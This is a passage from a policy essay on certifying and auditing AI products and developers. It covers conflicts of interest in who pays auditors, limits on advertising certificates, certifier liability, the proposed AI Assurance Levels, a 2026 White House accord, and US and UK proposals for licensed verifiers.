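Accreditation is meant to keep out incompetent certifiers, and disclosing who pays a certifier warns readers that it may be biased. Browser makers can reject a certificate authority's auditor, as Mozilla did with WoSign's, but certificate authorities still choose and pay their auditors.

For AI, Desai recommends that assessors disclose commercial relationships before an assessment starts and that someone independent review its quality. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation.

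Disclosure alone may do little. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

Better evidence supports changing who pays. Esther Duflo and colleagues also tested a remedy in Gujarat, where auditors had been falsely reporting that factories met the pollution limit. They randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear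 which mattered most. An AI marketplace could copy the arrangement by collecting fees from vendors and choosing the assessor itself.

It may be too early to accredit AI assessors, because nobody yet knows how to do the work well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that measure what the assessor wants to measure. An accredited assessor could carry out a poor test competently, and readers might trust the result more because of the accreditation.

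### Limits on advertising a certificate

Many misreadings of scope begin with the vendor's own marketing. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers follow, sets strict rules for that marketing. A certified company may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. The company must not imply that the certificate covers activities outside its scope, and must change its advertising if the certifier narrows the scope. The certifier must act on misuse and withdraw the certificate if necessary.

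The rule about packaging is hard to apply to a chatbot because the standard defines packaging as something a person can remove without damaging what is inside. Still, a company that puts an ISO/IEC 42001 badge beside its chatbot's text box is probably breaking the rule, because users would take the badge to describe the chatbot. The same badge would be fine on a page about how the company is run.

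These rules depend on certifiers to discipline their own customers. They also don't cover AIUC-1, so they can't prevent a phrase like KPMG's "AI-native operations".

Public authorities have fewer conflicts of interest but act slowly. In 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against ControlScan, which sold security and privacy seals for websites. ControlScan had done little or nothing to verify some of the sites, and its seals showed the current date although it didn't check the sites every day. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 yearly reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, but by then visitors had been seeing some of those seals for years.

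EU consumer law forbids traders to display a trust mark without permission. It also forbids them to claim that a private body has approved a product without complying with the terms of the approval. A certifier could use the second rule by writing its limits on advertising into those terms. But the law protects consumers, so it doesn't cover a hospital buying a note-taking tool.

The U.S. House of Representatives draft would bar a frontier developer from giving a false impression of catastrophic risk, but only in the report it must publish about a new model. The rule would not cover advertisements or badges.

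The usual objection to tight rules is that authorities can't easily prove a vague word such as "trusted" false, and that honest vendors will be too nervous to mention their certificates at all. A certifier could solve much of this by specifying in its contract the sentence the vendor may use. For example, Northmoor could allow Larkspur to quote only the first line of its scope statement, then search the web for its own name every month to check that Larkspur complies.

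### Liability to people who rely on a certificate

People who rely on a certificate usually have no contract with the certifier, so a careless certifier may not be liable to them. Website certificate authorities (CAs) appeared to address this with warranties, some for more than $1 million. Typically, a visitor could claim only after losing money in a card payment to a site whose certificate the CA had wrongly issued. A visitor cheated by a fraudulent shop with an accurate certificate would get nothing. The warranty closely matched the certificate's scope, but a shopper who saw "$1 million warranty" beside a security seal could easily have thought it covered the purchase.

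The CA/Browser Forum's liability rules are modest. A CA may cap its liability for EV certificates, but at no less than $2,000 per person for a proven claim. For website certificates generally, a CA that followed the rules may disclaim liability altogether. Examples of visitors paid under a warranty are very hard to find, perhaps because false certificates are rare and few victims know a warranty exists.

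The EU's law on electronic trust services, which covers many European CAs, has a more useful rule. A provider is liable for harm it causes through negligence, but not for harm from uses that exceed limits it disclosed to customers in advance and that third parties can recognise. This gives a certifier a financial reason to make its scope visible. Under a similar rule for AI, Northmoor's list of unchecked properties would not protect it from liability if the list were in a report that shops never see.

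Courts have disagreed about what certifiers of medical devices are responsible for. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified the quality system of PIP, a French firm that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU's top court held in 2017 that such a certifier had no general duty to inspect the devices or make unannounced visits, although it did have to act on signs of trouble. A German court then rejected a patient's claim, but a French appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. The patients needed someone to check what was in the implants, and an audit of a quality system doesn't have to include that check.

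Certifiers would object that an assessor who earns £40,000 for a test can't insure against every loss that thousands of customers might suffer. A cap on liability would help, for instance at ten times the fee per claim. Certifiers should be liable only when they were careless about something inside their stated scope.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state how much confidence a reader can have in the conclusions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers.

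| Level | How the auditor works | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | As in the best current practice, relies heavily on information from the company and looks mainly at particular systems | The findings hold for the systems examined, if the company's information was correct |
| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and considers risks across the company | The findings say something about the company as a whole, but a determined company could still have misled the auditor |
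| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across the relevant systems, processes and risks | Stronger findings, but nobody can yet carry out such an audit |
| AAL-4 | Checks enough to rule out deception that would matter to the result | The company didn't mislead the auditor on anything important, but nobody can yet carry out such an audit |

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A buyer should be suspicious if a vendor claims AAL-3 or AAL-4 today.

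The levels describe the examination, not its result. If an AAL-2 audit found a company's safeguards to be poor, the company could still truthfully advertise that it had completed an AAL-2 audit. Buyers faced the same problem with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, whose levels run from 1 to 7 and mostly measure how thoroughly the evaluators looked. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached level 4 in 2002. The evaluation assumed that the system's users were well managed and not hostile, an assumption that did not fit the internet, so a customer who took "level 4" as a measure of security against hackers was mistaken.

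To prevent the same mistake, a certifier should print the conclusion and scope beside every AAL. The proposal partly provides for this by calling for standard reports that state the scope, level and reasoning. It also warns against "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one part of a company's work and draws conclusions about the whole.

Two of the listed contributors work for AIUC and one for UL Solutions, companies that certify AI and would probably gain from more demand for audits. The levels are still a good idea, because they require an auditor to disclose how much it accepted without checking.

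### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

According to Mascellino, a company should have four layers of oversight under the two-page accord: internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

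Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, is right that the accord doesn't define who counts as an assessor or give a test for independence. Its phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover an accounting firm or a two-person consultancy. The promised meetings may produce definitions, but the companies would then be writing the rules for their own examiners.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to put minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditor may therefore start before it has those standards to audit against, and it has no deadline for finishing. If a company announces in January that it "has an external safety auditor", readers can infer only that it has signed a contract.

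The headline of that article overstates the scope of the audit by saying that the auditors monitor model safety. The table of commitments below assigns that monitoring to an internal team, and under the accord the outside auditor assesses only whether the controls work.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the terms as "police yourselves". That is a little harsh, since the accord asks for outside assessors, but nobody outside the companies can enforce the accord.

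### Licensed verifiers and legal protection

Under some American proposals, the government would license private "independent verification organisations" to examine AI developers. Licensing would settle Desai's question about who is qualified. Several of these proposals would also change who can sue whom, which can give a certificate legal effects well beyond its scope.

An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage if the AI held a certificate from a state-approved private body at the time of the injury. Suppose such a body had examined the hospital's note-taking tool mainly for data security, and the tool then wrote down the wrong dose. The defence could protect the supplier from a claim by the patient, who had never seen the certificate, even though nobody had checked whether the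 tool recorded doses correctly. A safer rule would give the defence only when the certifier had examined the property that failed, in the version and use that caused the harm.

Supporters of a defence argue, reasonably, that developers will not submit to demanding outside checks without some reward. But if every certificate earns the same reward, developers will look for the one that is easiest to get.

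The U.S. House of Representatives draft gives the protection to the verifier. A large frontier developer (with revenue above $500 million) would have to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. Nobody could then sue the verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had audited. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". A company that lost a billion dollars of property in such a catastrophe could recover nothing from the verifier, even if the verifier had lied on purpose.

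There is a case for some protection, since no audit firm could pay for a disaster on that scale and few would apply for a licence if they had to. The draft also keeps other pressures on verifiers, including a requirement that the federal official in charge revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe. But that official might learn of a careless audit only after the harm, and full immunity removes one of the verifier's best reasons to audit more carefully beforehand.

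The draft's rules on scope itself are fairly good. Each report must describe what the audit covered, the period, the materials and methods, and any limits on the verifier's access. A senior person must sign a statement that the report omits nothing material. If the verifier later decides that an important finding no longer holds, it has seven days to tell the government. None of the certificates now sold to AI buyers seems to come with such a firm duty to warn of an outdated finding.

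However, the reports go to the government, the draft exempts them from freedom-of-information requests, and its section on audits doesn't require anyone to publish them. The developer would have to disclose the extent to which it used third parties to assess a new model. The public would therefore learn that third parties were involved but would not see the reports' pages on scope.

People could also misread the result. Under the draft, protection against catastrophe is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model with a substantial risk could pass if its benefits were large enough. The definition of catastrophic risk covers harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property losses, so a favourable finding would not address the risk of a wrong dose for one patient.

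### The United Kingdom's roadmap

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government says it will bring together a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics for assessors, define the skills they need and work out what information they should get from their clients. A register or certificate for individual professionals could follow, perhaps for auditors first.

The roadmap considered accrediting assessment firms and certifying their methods, but judged the market too immature for either. It cites the unclear quality of the services on sale and the risk that a certified method would suggest that experts agree when they don't. Certification of AI products was outside the roadmap's remit. It is unusual for a government to decline to create a certificate partly because people might read too much into it.

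Still, a professional register creates another attestation that buyers could misread. If a supplier writes that a "registered AI auditor" examined its product, a buyer might take this as a judgement on the product, although registration describes only the auditor. A code of ethics could prevent some of this by requiring members to correct clients who misuse their names. Until the consortium settles such details, a British buyer has little official help in telling a good assessment from a bad one.

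### Whether strict rules make certificates useless

Vendors may say that rules like these make certificates too expensive. The UK government cites a 2021 survey in which Common Criteria certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms didn't seek it because of the price. Desai warns that small developers may be unable to afford AI assurance. Buyers would then see certificates mostly on products from large companies, whether or not those products were safer.

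This is a good argument against frequent full tests and unlimited liability, but a weak one against the other rules. A certifier has to decide the scope before it can start work, so publishing the scope, naming who paid and prescribing one sentence for advertisements should take hours rather than months. Clear scope could also help a small vendor, which could pay for a narrow test of one agent and show buyers exactly what the test covered. Under vague rules, that vendor has to compete with large companies whose certificates sound more general.

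Vendors may also object that certificates will become too hedged to use. Liability does encourage this, because the safest course for a lawyer is to disclaim everything. Deloitte's report on Entrust openly discloses its limits, but few customers would finish it. Rules should therefore require certifiers to list specific exclusions, with the most harmful first, and give them no legal protection for blanket disclaimers. A hospital that reads "We did not test doses" knows what it still has to test, which it could not learn from "no warranty of fitness for any purpose."

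Some certificates would lose their buyers under these rules, especially those that sell because people misunderstand them. Their certifiers would lose income, but a hospital that stopped asking suppliers for such a certificate could instead ask them to pay for a trial on its own wards.
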